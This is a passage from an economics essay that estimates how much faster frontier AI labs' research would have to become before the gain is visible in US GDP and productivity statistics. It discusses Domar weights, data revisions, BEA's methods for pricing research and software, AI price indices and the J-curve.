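2. Data on how labs split their compute are scarce, so they assign half to research and training and half to answering queries. Each half is worth $109.6 billion.
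3. They count the research half at cost, as investment. They multiply the other half by 1.5 to allow for the profit that labs make on their models and for the software around them, which gives $164.4 billion of AI services.
4. They subtract $11.9 billion for electricity, $11.0 billion for the staff who build and run the services and $0.4 billion for data-centre workers. This leaves $250.7 billion.

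A second estimate, made from worldwide chip sales as a check, roughly agrees with the first after an adjustment for geography. This supports the figure of $219 billion for compute, but it doesn't test the even split or the markup of 1.5, which are assumptions.

AI GDP is close to the middle case in the table, but this is largely a coincidence. The figure is for 2025, when the labs were much smaller, and it covers every user of AI chips in the United States, including cloud companies, start-ups and firms that run models for their own purposes. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier labs. AI GDP also includes the chips' earnings, which go to a cloud company when a lab rents its chips.

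The difference is largest for services. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13.1 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and Anthropic's was $4.6 billion, according to Sacra. Korinek and McKelvey's $164 billion is more than nine times the sum. Some of the gap is AI that companies use internally or give away, and some is other firms' sales, but part of it may be error, since nobody observed the $164 billion as revenue. AI GDP is best read as a rough measure of everything that runs on AI chips, so it would be a poor weight for a speedup only inside OpenAI and Anthropic.

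### What makes the weight uncertain

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power. Cape Fear Advisors report that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. Renting compute doesn't change a lab's Domar weight, but it greatly reduces its value-added share. In the example above, OpenAI produces $90 billion of services and research and buys $50 billion of compute, so its own value added is at most $40 billion, or 0.12% of GDP. Labs therefore look less than half as large when measured by value added as they do by Domar weight.

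The price of rented compute also affects the research weight. Statisticians value research at cost, so a lab that pays more for the same chips appears to do more research in current dollars. Anthropic says compute on short-term contracts costs significantly more than compute on multi-year contracts, and it used $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter.

Sales through partners also complicate the comparison. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Anthropic counts everything the customer pays as revenue and records the partner's cut as a marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. OpenAI's $50 billion excludes the partners' cut. The $70 billion in the high case comes from a widely reported estimate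 that included it (Axios, October 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). Strictly, the partner's cut pays for the partner's work and belongs in the partner's weight, so $80 billion is somewhat too high for Anthropic.

Sales to foreign customers can count towards US GDP. If a German insurer subscribes to a model that a lab develops and runs in the United States, the subscription is a US export, and exports are part of GDP. But if the lab serves the insurer from a data centre in Europe or books the sale through a European subsidiary, some of the output may belong in another country's GDP. Carpinelli and colleagues cite estimates that only about half of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States, and say it is unclear how that translates into the revenues of US companies. The weights in the table use worldwide sales and worldwide research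 spending, so any correction would lower them.

The labs' losses are mainly a result of how companies report research, so they are a weak reason to doubt that the labs produce much of value. OpenAI deducts its research spending from its profits immediately. In the third quarter it had revenue of $10 billion and costs of about $21 billion. If $10 billion of those costs were research, a national accountant would add $10 billion of investment to the company's output, and the loss would shrink from $10.9 billion to about $1 billion. Anthropic's operating loss in the same quarter was only $567 million, even after deducting research spending, so the same treatment would give it a large operating surplus. This treatment assumes that research is worth what it cost, so neither result can prove that it was.

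Many people use chatbots without paying. Korinek and McKelvey point out that revenue-based statistics omit these services, whereas a compute-based estimate includes them. If a lab doubled the quality of its free chatbot, users could benefit a lot, but the chatbot's sales weight would still be zero, apart from any advertising revenue.

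## How large a speedup would have to be to show in GDP

Assume for the moment that statisticians measure everything perfectly, including the quality of AI services and the value of research that a lab keeps to itself. (In practice, price indices can hide much of the gain.) Under the share rule, a sector with Domar weight $D$ can add $x$ log points to the economy's growth in one year only if it multiplies its own productivity that year by

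$$e^{x/(100D)}.$$

For example, a sector with a weight of 1% must raise its productivity by 50 log points, a factor of about 1.65 ($e^{0.5}$), to add 0.5 percentage points to the economy's growth.

| Domar weight | Multiple needed to add 0.5 points to one year's growth | Growth from a single tenfold jump, log points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 148 | 0.23 |
| 0.5% | 2.7 | 1.15 |
| 1% | 1.65 | 2.3 |
| 3% | 1.18 | 6.9 |

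The multiple rises very fast as the weight falls, because the weight is in the exponent. Halving the weight squares the multiple, and cutting it to a tenth raises the multiple to the tenth power. (Nobody should take the 148 literally, since the rule is reliable only for small gains.)

The frontier labs' weight in late 2026 is roughly 1%, so they would have to become 65% more productive within a year to add half a percentage point to GDP growth. That is a modest gain by the standards of AI, but they would have to repeat it every year to keep growth half a point higher, and after five years they would be 12 times as productive as at the start.

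### A jump in level and a lasting rise in growth

Suppose a lab used to produce 10 research results a month and now produces 100 with the same staff and computing power. Its research output jumps once, then stays at 100 a month and adds nothing further to growth. But AI service productivity depends on all the results the lab has accumulated, so it improves faster than before for as long as the lab keeps producing 100 a month.

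If research and services each have a weight of 0.5%, which is close to the middle estimates for all the labs together, the jump in research output adds 0.5% of 230 log points, or 1.15 points, to growth in the year it happens. Growth then returns to its old rate, and GDP stays about 1.15% higher than it would have been.

Suppose AI service productivity was doubling every year before the speedup. That is 69 log points a year, which adds 0.35 points to the economy's growth. Ten times as many research results probably won't make services improve ten times as fast, since some results overlap and a large training run still takes weeks or months. Say they improve three times as fast, with three doublings a year. Services then add 1.04 points a year, 0.69 more than before.

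| Extra growth, percentage points | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research output | 1.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 |
| AI service productivity | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 3.5 |

The research jump adds more to GDP in the first year, but the faster improvement in services has added more by the end of the second. On a chart of annual growth rates, the jump would look like one good year, which an economist could easily mistake for a recovery or a statistical fluke, while the change in services would look like a new trend. If research productivity later fell back to its old level, research output would drop and GDP would lose the 1.15%, whereas if services went back to improving at their old rate, they would keep what they had already gained.

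### Revisions

Whether anyone would notice such changes depends on how noisy the figures are. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has already raised its estimate of worker productivity growth for the year to the third quarter of 2026 from 2.1% to 2.4%, as Mutikani (2026) reports in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*. If the labs had a weight of 1%, they would have had to become 35% more productive to move the figure as much as this revision did.

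The change came mostly from GDP. Chinn (2026) notes in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* that the second estimate of third-quarter GDP growth was 0.9 points above the first, at an annual rate. That is large by recent standards. According to *The Reliability of BEA Statistics* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026), from 2000 to 2024 the estimate of quarterly growth changed by an average of 0.52 points between the first estimate, 30 days after the quarter ends, and the third, 60 days later. These revisions have more than halved since 2010–2014 because the bureau now gets some of its source data sooner.

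But the third estimate isn't final. The bureau revises its figures every year as tax records and fuller surveys arrive, and about every five years it also changes definitions and methods. *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components* (Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf, 2024) compares the first estimates for 1999 to 2022 with the latest ones. The average revision to real quarterly growth, whether up or down, was 1.21 percentage points at an annual rate. Upward and downward revisions cancelled out on average, so there is no bias that a forecaster could correct for in advance.

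Annual growth estimates are more reliable than quarterly ones, because errors in different quarters partly cancel and seasonal adjustment no longer matters. Fixler and colleagues find an average revision of 0.37 percentage points from the early annual estimate of real growth to the latest. That is as large as the effect of a 45% productivity gain in a sector with a weight of 1%. Their average revisions for later estimates are larger, between 0.62 and 0.71 points, which is odd because the revisions to current-dollar growth get smaller as more data come in.

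Revisions to hours worked also change measured productivity. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) lowered its estimates of hours from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 and left output unchanged. Partly as a result, estimated average productivity growth since late 2019 rose from 2.0% to 2.2% a year, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). To produce the same 0.2-point rise, the labs would have had to become 22% more productive every year, even with a weight of 1% throughout, which they didn't have.

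### Variation from year to year

Annual productivity growth would vary a lot even if it were measured perfectly. The same release puts it at 2.1% in 2021, −1.5% in 2022, 2.0% in 2023, 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025. The pandemic explains much of the swing in the first two years, but large swings are common. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) found that the standard deviation of annual growth from 1948 to 2003, a measure of its typical distance from the average, was about as large as the two big changes in trend over that period. Trend growth fell from about 3% to 1.5% in the 1970s and rose again to nearly 3% in the late 1990s, so the standard deviation was about 1.5 percentage points.

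A speedup is harder to detect in quarterly figures than in annual ones because quarterly growth varies more. *Tracking the New Economy* (Kahn and Rich, 2003) puts average quarterly growth since the war at 2.2%, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points, both at annual rates. An extra half point of growth a year is an eighth of the quarterly standard deviation and a third of the annual one.

### How long economists took to notice past changes

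Economists usually date the productivity slowdown of the 1970s to 1973, but they took about five years to appreciate its full size. Edge and colleagues went through old annual reports from the US president's Council of Economic Advisers and found that the council's estimate of trend productivity growth was 2.8% in 1970, 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979.

Economists now date the 1990s acceleration in productivity to the middle of the decade, but the Congressional Budget Office barely changed its estimate of long-run growth until 1998.

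| Published early in | Budget office's estimate of long-run productivity growth | Productivity growth in 1996, as then measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1998 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| 1999 | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| 2001 | 2.7% | 2.5% |

In early 1997, economists were looking at data in which productivity had slowed down. Revisions later more than tripled the growth rate for 1996. An article on the period, *The 1990s Acceleration in Labor Productivity*, describes revisions that were at times large enough to reverse economists' first conclusions. At the Federal Reserve, policymakers formed their early impressions largely from anecdotes, and the official data caught up only later, as Anderson and Kliesen (2012) describe in *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?*

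Edge and colleagues found that a very simple formula reproduces how forecasters changed their minds. It comes from the Kalman filter, a standard method for separating a slowly changing trend from noise:

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + 0.115 \times (\text{latest growth} - \text{old estimate}).$$

Each year, forecasters raise or lower their estimate of the trend by about a ninth (0.115) of the latest surprise. This is sensible when most surprises are noise, but it makes learning slow. If the trend rises and stays higher, their estimate reflects 12% of the rise after one year, 31% after three and 46% after five. A lasting rise of half a point would therefore move their estimate by less than a quarter of a point in five years, even with accurate data. The 0.115 figure is uncertain, though values near 0.10 fit the surveys best.

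Other data can help detect a change in trend growth sooner. In standard growth theory, consumption and pay (both relative to hours worked) follow the same long-run trend as output per hour. Kahn and Rich built a model in which this shared trend switches between high and low growth, with a separate component for the business cycle. Productivity data alone could not establish that a switch had occurred in the 1990s. With consumption and pay added, the model detects the switch within two years of the date that later data suggest. But it needed data through the end of 1999, and productivity growth had been about a percentage point higher since 1996.

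### The acceleration since 2022

Economists now face the same problem with AI. Syverson's *Understanding AI and Productivity* (August 2026), written for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, excludes the pandemic years and finds that labour productivity growth rose from about 1.5% a year in the 2010s to about 2.2% from mid-2022. If the faster growth lasts a decade, GDP per person will be 7% higher than it would have been otherwise. Earlier general-purpose technologies, such as the computer, raised GDP per person by more.

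Syverson thinks it's unlikely that AI alone started the acceleration, because AI investment was still tiny in 2022. Job changes and business formation, which both rose during the pandemic, fit the timing better. AI may be contributing by now, and he finds this more plausible the longer the acceleration lasts.

The share rule supports him on the timing, at least for the labs' own productivity. Even at the start of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined sales were about 0.1% of GDP. A sector with a weight of 0.1% would have to multiply its productivity by about 1,100 every year to add 0.7 points. Any large contribution from AI in 2022 or 2023 would therefore have had to come from companies that used it.

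If AI use had caused the acceleration, productivity growth should have risen more in industries that use more AI. Syverson calculated how much each sector's contribution to productivity growth changed between 2007–2019 and 2019–2025, then compared that change with the share of the sector's firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI. The correlation is positive but so weak that it could be chance, mainly because retail productivity accelerated a lot although few retailers use AI. Without retail the correlation more than doubles, but Syverson admits that excluding a sector because it doesn't fit is risky.

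Economists at the Kansas City Fed got a similar result. They multiplied each industry's productivity growth by its share of value added and compared the results with the same Census survey (Kansas City Fed, 2026). In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) conclude that a few industries account for most of the pickup. Industries that use more AI grew faster, but this explains little of the change in the total.

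It isn't even certain that the trend has changed. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a model with a high-growth and a low-growth state, like Kahn and Rich's. With data to the end of 2025, the probability of the high-growth state is 57% based on labour productivity but only 21% based on TFP, the measure Hulten's theorem uses. When the bank's economists ran the model on data only up to 1997, the results were similarly inconclusive about the 1990s boom, which had already begun. Others are more confident. The Productivity Institute's bulletin *Q1 2026* puts trend growth at 2.5% in early 2026, the strongest since the revival of 1997 to 2005.

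Syverson also warns that the figures may understate AI's effect for years. A company that pays employees to reorganise its work around AI is making an investment, but statisticians count the employees' hours and not the better organisation they create. Measured productivity is therefore too low while companies are investing and too high later, when they benefit from an asset missing from the accounts. Syverson and his co-authors found that the understatement could last more than a decade for earlier technologies.

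### The smallest speedup that would stand out

Suppose the old trend is known, and annual GDP growth varies around it with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, independently from year to year. Average growth over $n$ years then has a standard error of $1.5/\sqrt{n}$ points. By the rough rule that a rise stands out once it is twice the standard error, average growth has to be at least $3/\sqrt{n}$ points above the old trend.

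The test fits past experience fairly well. A rise of 1.5 points, like the one in the 1990s, passes after four years, about as long as economists needed to detect it. The 0.7 points that Syverson describes would take about 18 years to pass.

| | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra growth needed, points a year | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Multiple needed each year, weight 0.5% | 400 | 32 | 15 |
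| Multiple needed each year, weight 1% | 20 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Multiple needed each year, weight 3% | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

With a weight of 0.1%, output would still have to multiply by about 670,000 every year for five years to stand out, so an acceleration in a sector that small would never be visible. A one-time tenfold jump in research output with a weight of 0.5% wouldn't be visible either, because it adds 1.15 percentage points to growth in one year, less than one standard deviation, and averaging over more years dilutes it.

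The multiples describe productivity, but the question is how much faster the research itself would have to go. Using the weights from the earlier example (0.5% each for research and services, with service productivity normally doubling every year), suppose research becomes $k$ times as productive and services improve $k$ times as fast. The speedup stands out after $n$ years if

$$0.005\,\big[\,100\ln k + 69\,n\,(k-1)\,\big] \ \ge\ 3\sqrt{n}.$$

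The first term in the brackets is the one-off jump in research output, and the second is the extra improvement in services, which builds up each year.

| Smallest research speedup that stands out | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services improve in proportion to research | 7 times | 5 times | 4.4 times |
| Ten times the research makes services improve three times as fast | 28 times | 23 times | 19 times |

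So if every frontier lab's research became four times as productive and stayed that way for five years, even perfectly accurate productivity statistics would probably not be enough to tell whether anything had happened. The sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss is a different quantity, but if research productivity at all the labs had risen by that much, the effect would only just be detectable after a full year, under the more generous assumption. The break in OpenAI's data came in February 2026, so the year to the third quarter includes only about seven months of the acceleration.

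These thresholds are rough. Much of the historical variation comes from recessions and the pandemic, and bad years tend to follow unusually good ones, so averages may stabilize in fewer years than the test assumes. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the proportional case requires speedups of 4.6, 3.7 and 3.2 times. The labs' weight is also growing quickly, so their gains become easier to detect each year.

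The normal pace of improvement matters even more. Korinek and McKelvey's price index for running AI models falls 94% a year, which would mean AI services normally improve about 17-fold a year rather than twofold. Research would then have to go only 2.8 times as fast to stand out after one year, and 1.9 times as fast after five. But with a weight of 0.5%, that normal pace would already be adding 1.4 points a year to US growth, more than half of the 2.4% growth in the latest figures. Either the index greatly overstates how fast AI services are improving, or most of the improvement never reaches the official statistics.

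## What the national accounts record when a lab speeds up

Those thresholds assume perfect measurement, but the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, would at first record almost none of a lab's speedup. Suppose a lab spends $40 billion a year on research, about as much as OpenAI by the estimate above, and its research becomes ten times as productive while its spending stays the same. BEA could record the improvement either in the research itself or later in the services the lab sells.

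### Research valued at cost

BEA has counted research as investment since 2013. Its definition, given in *Private Fixed Investment* (2019), covers work on new products, better versions of existing ones and more efficient production methods, which includes most of what a lab's researchers do. Private research investment was $796.5 billion in 2024, according to BEA's *Updated Summary of NIPA Methodologies* (2025). In the middle case, the frontier labs' research would run at roughly $144 billion a year in late 2026, or 18% of the 2024 total.

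Statisticians value such research at cost, including wages, purchased inputs (which would cover rented compute) and a return on the equipment that the company owns (BEA, *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts*, 2021). The lab in the example therefore adds $40 billion to investment in current dollars both before and after the speedup.

BEA treats software that a company writes for its own use as a separate kind of investment. If the company writes a program to sell copies of it, the work counts as research instead. A frontier model doesn't fit either description well, because a lab keeps the model and sells its answers.

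The choice matters because BEA estimates the costs of research and in-house software differently. For research, it relies mainly on surveys in which companies report what they spent. For in-house software, it multiplies the number of programmers and systems analysts by their wages, then halves the result on the assumption that they spend half their time on new software. It adds the cost of other inputs in proportion to pay, using ratios mostly from a census held every five years. This is reasonable for a bank's software department, but a lab's biggest research expense is compute, and its ratio of compute to pay is much higher than usual. If BEA classified a frontier model as in-house software, it could miss much of the cost.

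The early estimates can also miss research spending by private companies. BEA extrapolates the trend for its first estimate of business research each quarter and draws on the financial reports of publicly traded companies for the next two. Anthropic filed to go public only in October 2026, so its earlier research spending had to enter the accounts through slower sources.

### The price of a discovery

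BEA needs a price index to convert research spending into a real quantity of research. Most companies use their research themselves, so it has no market price, and no two discoveries are alike, so research has no obvious unit to price. Robbins, Belay and colleagues (2012) developed a method for the agency in *Industry-level Output Price Indexes for R&D*.

They start with what researchers buy: the labour of scientists and support staff, materials, the wear on equipment, and overheads. Together these give an index of input costs. If BEA used it directly, it would be assuming that research never becomes more productive, since twice the inputs would always count as twice the research. Robbins and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of productivity growth:

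$$g_{\text{price of research}} = g_{\text{input costs}} - g_{A}.$$

Ideally, $g_A$ would be the productivity growth of research. Nobody publishes a regular measure of that, and Robbins and colleagues call the choice of a substitute the most difficult question they face. They looked at engineering firms, architects, software publishers and medical laboratories, whose work is somewhat like research. But productivity trends differed so much across these industries that choosing one would have been arbitrary, so they used TFP for the whole private nonfarm business sector.

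From 1998 to 2007, the costs of business research rose by 2.7% a year, while the adjusted price index rose by 1.2%. The 1.5-point difference is the productivity growth that the method attributes to researchers.

A little algebra shows what this means for a lab. Its spending grows at the rate of its input prices plus the rate at which it buys more inputs. If its input prices follow the index, then

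$$g_{\text{real research}} = \underbrace{g_{\text{input costs}} + g_{\text{inputs}}}_{\text{spending}} - \underbrace{\left(g_{\text{input costs}} - g_{\text{TFP}}\right)}_{\text{price}} = g_{\text{inputs}} + g_{\text{TFP}}.$$

A lab's own research productivity could rise tenfold or fall to zero without changing the amount of research recorded in the national accounts, unless TFP in the whole economy also changed. Growth in the research figures reflects only the growth of inputs and the economy-wide average TFP growth that BEA adds, so the figures don't measure an acceleration in the labs' own productivity.

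The method is still a defensible choice for official statistics. One study that Robbins and colleagues discuss, by Corrado, Goodridge and Haskel, estimated that the price of research in the United Kingdom fell by 7.5% a year over two decades or more, which implies rapid productivity growth. But in the drug industry, counts of new drugs per dollar suggest that research productivity has been falling. An agency that has to cover car makers, drug companies and AI labs with regularly updated data almost has to use some kind of average. However, the average is a poor guide to a lab whose research productivity has just changed a lot.

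BEA seems to use much the same method today. The 2021 handbook describes a productivity-adjusted index of input costs, and the 2025 summary lists a cost index based mainly on wages. The handbook is not quite consistent about research by software publishers and computer services firms, the industries where a lab might belong. Its summary of methods lists a mixture of a software price index and an input-cost index for this research, while its text describes only the general method. The index for in-house software is a similar mixture. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) announces new price indices for legal services and consumer software, but none for research or in-house software.

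### Ten times the results, 3.5% less research

The official price index for US research rose 3.7%, from 119.4 in 2024 to 123.8 in 2025, according to BEA's *Gross Domestic Product* (2026). If the lab in the example spent $40 billion in both years, its recorded real research would have fallen by 3.5%, even though it produced ten times as many results.

The figures in the table depend heavily on the price index. The last row assumes that the price of research falls in line with the cost of each result.

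| Change in the price of research | Real research in 2025, at 2024 prices | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Up 3.7% (BEA's index) | $38.6 billion | −3.5% |
| Down 7.5% (the British estimate) | $43.2 billion | +8.1% |
| Down 90% (cost per result) | $400 billion | +900% |

The last row is probably too high, because some of the new results will overlap and a lab presumably tries its best ideas first. Ten times as many results are therefore likely to be worth less than ten times as much. But it is hard to think of a sensible measure by which the lab's research shrank.

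In the middle case, research at all the labs together is about 0.45% of GDP. If research output were measured perfectly and each result counted equally, a tenfold jump in it would add 1.0 percentage point to that year's GDP growth. Under BEA's index, with flat spending, the labs' research would instead lower measured growth by slightly less than 0.02 points.

Real US research grew 8.6% in 2022, 4.1% in 2023, 1.8% in 2024 and 1.4% in 2025, according to BEA's *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2026). Growth in recorded research slowed while AI companies were multiplying their computing power. Most US research has nothing to do with frontier AI, so this doesn't mean that the labs slowed down, but no acceleration inside them is visible in these figures.

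Some of the labs' research may be missing from the national accounts even in current dollars. Private research added 0.06 percentage points to GDP growth in 2025, according to BEA's *Contributions to Percent Change in Real Gross Domestic Product* (2026). Since private research is about 2.7% of GDP, it must have grown by roughly 2% in real terms. With prices up 3.7%, spending would have risen by a little under $50 billion. But by Korinek and McKelvey's estimates, the compute used for US AI research and training was worth $64 billion more in 2025 than in 2024. Unless other research shrank, BEA missed part of the increase or put it in another category. This is only a rough check, because Korinek and McKelvey assume that research takes half of all AI compute, and BEA has revised its accounts since publishing these figures.

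### When the lab sells something better

Eventually the lab puts its discoveries into the services it sells, and the improvement has another chance to reach GDP. What BEA records at that point depends on who buys the services.

Suppose a tax preparer pays the lab $5 million a year to use its models and sells $100 million of tax returns to households. GDP includes the $100 million, which already covers the $5 million. Now the lab's models become twice as good at the same price. With a perfect price index, the lab's real output doubles, but so do the tax preparer's real purchases, and the two changes cancel. Real GDP rises only if the tax preparer produces more or better returns, or if workers it no longer needs produce something elsewhere.

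A bad price index for AI services that firms buy leaves total GDP unchanged. Economists would credit too much productivity growth to the buyer, such as a tax preparer, and too little to the lab, but the total would be right. This limits how much of AI's effect can be hidden by mismeasured AI prices.

But the sum is right only if BEA measures the customer's own output well, and in services it often can't. In its September 2026 revision, BEA planned to start using a survey of the industry's payrolls to estimate the quantity of portfolio management that consumers buy. If AI let the same staff manage twice as many portfolios, a measure based on employment would show no change. BEA measures the work of federal civil servants by counting full-time-equivalent employees, adjusted for their grades and hours, and it deflates the output of nonprofit organisations with input prices. An AI model could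 make any of these workers much more productive without BEA recording extra output.

Household subscriptions to AI are final spending, so the price of AI affects real GDP. Suppose a chatbot costs $20 a month two years in a row, but the subscriber gets a far better model in the second year. If the price index shows no change, each subscription counts as the same quantity of AI in both years. To record the improvement, statisticians have to treat it as a price cut.

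Statisticians have long adjusted computer prices for quality. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) points out that the consumer price index for computers fell by three-quarters from 2005 to 2018, or about 10% a year. The index estimates what a machine with the features of a standard 2005 model would have cost in 2018, when hardly anyone would still have wanted one. The price people actually paid for a computer didn't fall by three-quarters.

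For software, the adjustment is cruder. BEA starts with a producer price index for packaged software and corrects it using studies that compare *matched-model* and *hedonic* indexes. A matched-model index follows the price of the same product over time, so it can miss an improvement that arrives as a new product at the old price. A hedonic index uses statistics to estimate what buyers pay for each feature and can pick up some of these improvements. For consumer software, BEA's new index combines the consumer price index for software with producer prices for games and for hosting and similar services. None of these components is specific to AI models, so the index probably doesn't follow the models' quality closely.

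Free chatbots add no sales to GDP. Advertising doesn't change this much, because most advertisers are firms, and their ad spending is an intermediate input.

### What a full quality adjustment would show

Korinek and McKelvey try to build price indices for AI like the ones statisticians already build for computers. They take prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers pay to use models from many companies. They sort models into tiers by benchmark performance and track the price per million tokens of the cheapest model in each tier. A new top tier enters the index only in the month after it appears, so the index measures how quickly each level of ability gets cheaper once it is on sale.

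By this measure, the price of a token of given quality falls 97% a year, so a dollar buys 35 times as many tokens as a year earlier. But models' answers to the same questions also get about 2.2 times longer each year. Dividing 35 by 2.2 leaves a 16-fold gain in answers per dollar, which is equivalent to the 94% annual price decline mentioned earlier.

For research and training, the calculation uses an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds a year. On this basis, the real output of AI services grew about 39-fold in 2025, and that of research and training about ninefold. After electricity, labour and other inputs that come from the rest of the economy are subtracted, estimated real AI GDP grew about 2,600% in 2024 and 2,658% in 2025, compared with about 145% a year in current dollars.

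*Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) attributes more of the growth in AI production to better algorithms than to better chips or additional data centres. The labs' research mostly produces better algorithms, so BEA's research index cannot capture the largest source of growth in the paper's estimates.

How much could this matter for GDP? As an upper bound, they calculate that real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the improvement in AI services had passed into final output. The share rule gives a lower figure. AI GDP averaged about 0.6% of GDP over 2024 and 2025, and growth of 2,658% is 332 log points, so its total contribution in 2025 would be 1.9 points. (For changes this large, the answer depends a lot on the formula one uses to average the two years.)

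The rows of the table use the same weight and spending and differ only in the assumption about prices. The decline in the middle row would already be an outlier in official statistics, so it is close to the best one could expect from ordinary methods.

| Change in AI prices in 2025 | Real growth of AI GDP | Contribution to US growth, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 145% | 0.5 |
| Down 25% | 226% | 0.7 |
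| Korinek and McKelvey's indices | 2,658% | 1.9 |

Much of the 0.5 points in the first row comes from using more chips, so it isn't a productivity gain. The other 1.4 points in the last row come entirely from prices. A total of 1.9 points would be very hard to overlook in a year when output per hour rose 2.2%, so the labs' small share of GDP can't by itself explain why gains this large don't show up in the statistics. The deflator matters at least as much as that share. Either the official price indices miss most of the improvement, much of it never becomes useful output, or Korinek and McKelvey's indices exaggerate it.

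The indices probably overstate economic value. At 2023 prices, real AI GDP in 2025 comes to $31.2 trillion, more than the entire US economy produced in 2024, but nobody would have bought that much AI at those prices. The calculation assumes every token was as useful as the relatively few that people bought when tokens were expensive, but most of the extra tokens surely went to less valuable uses.

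The reliance on benchmark scores is another weakness. As Korinek and McKelvey point out, models do very well on standardised tests but are only starting to be broadly useful, and many people use powerful models for simple tasks. Someone who only needs email summaries gains nothing when a model that already summarises emails well gets a higher score in mathematics. Their calculation also combines estimates of what compute costs with the prices that customers pay, which works only if AI companies' profit margins haven't changed much.

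Korinek and McKelvey don't claim that errors in measuring AI are already large enough to change headline GDP materially. Their upper bound of 4 points assumes that every improvement reaches final output, which they don't believe. In a similar debate about the internet, the studies they cite found that mismeasurement was real but too small to explain weak productivity growth. Korinek and McKelvey expect AI to be different eventually, because it may replace human labour, whereas earlier technologies still depended on people's time and attention.

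### Data centres

Data centres are the part of the AI boom that GDP measures well. Suppose a company builds one with $6 billion of imported chips and servers and $4 billion of American construction and equipment. BEA records the whole $10 billion as investment, since it counts equipment wherever it was made. It then subtracts the $6 billion, because imports are "a subtraction in the calculation of GDP" (BEA 2026), so GDP rises by $4 billion. The subtraction only removes foreign production that investment had included, so importing a chip neither raises nor lowers GDP.

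Investment figures can make AI's contribution to growth look much bigger than it is. Before subtracting imports, real investment in information-processing equipment and software rose about 16% in 2025, after 6% in 2024, according to BEA's *Real private fixed investment, chained quantity index* (2026), while recorded research, adjusted for inflation, grew only 1.4% in 2025.

A research breakthrough can reduce recorded investment even as it raises research productivity. If a lab found a way to train the same model with half the compute and cut its budget to match, BEA would record less research, and the lab's suppliers might build fewer data centres. But labs have kept increasing their spending as their algorithms improved, so this effect has probably been small.

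### The productivity J-curve

Companies that adopt AI also make investments that BEA doesn't count, such as reorganising work. In the research behind Syverson's earlier warning about this cost, he and his co-authors named the resulting pattern the *productivity J-curve*: measured productivity first dips below its true level and later rises above it.

Suppose an accounting firm has 100 employees and sells $20 million of services a year. It assigns ten of them to spend a year redesigning its procedures around AI, and sales fall to $18 million. Recorded output per hour drops by 10%. But the firm has also produced new procedures, which cost about $2 million in staff time, so its total output hasn't fallen. The next year all 100 employees go back to serving clients and sell $23 million of services at the same prices. Recorded output per hour rises by 28%. Part of that increase is a return on the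 new procedures, but since they don't appear in the accounts as capital, economists attribute that part to TFP.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) counts a lab's research as an asset but values it at cost. If $40 billion of spending produces research that would once have cost $400 billion, the recorded asset is far too small. When the lab's services later improve, growth accountants will find little capital to explain the improvement and will attribute it to total factor productivity (TFP), provided that the price index captures the improvement at all.

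Counting more kinds of investment would reduce the problem. BEA's *Research Spotlight* shows that when the accounts include data and databases that companies build for themselves, some apparent productivity growth is counted as capital accumulation instead, and aggregate TFP is slightly lower. The change could be larger for AI companies, which put a lot of work into their training data.

The J-curve is a good reason to expect delays, but it is too easy to use as an excuse, because any disappointing productivity figure could be the bottom of a J. The claim that AI is depressing measured productivity now needs separate evidence that companies are spending heavily on reorganisation. Carollo and colleagues found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, which suggests that this spending is still modest across the whole economy and that the dip is probably small.

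## How Acemoglu uses the theorem to estimate the effect of AI

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel prize in 2024, applies the share rule to the people who use AI at work, rather than to the labs' own output. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimates that AI will raise US TFP by at most 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. At the time, Goldman Sachs was predicting that AI would add 1.5 points a year to US productivity growth.

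Acemoglu takes AI's abilities more or less as given and estimates how much they lower the cost of existing work. His number is therefore not an assessment of AI progress, though it is easy to mistake for one.

### From sectors to tasks

In Acemoglu's model, the economy makes a single final good by performing many tasks, such as reviewing contracts, answering customers' questions and driving trucks. Firms give each task to workers or to capital, which includes software. AI can lower the cost of a task by taking it over or by helping the workers who do it.

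For the purposes of Hulten's theorem, each task is a very small sector, and its weight is the share of GDP that firms spend on it. The weights add up to exactly one, unlike the Domar weights of companies, because tasks in the model don't buy inputs from each other. A task's productivity gain is the fall in its cost, so

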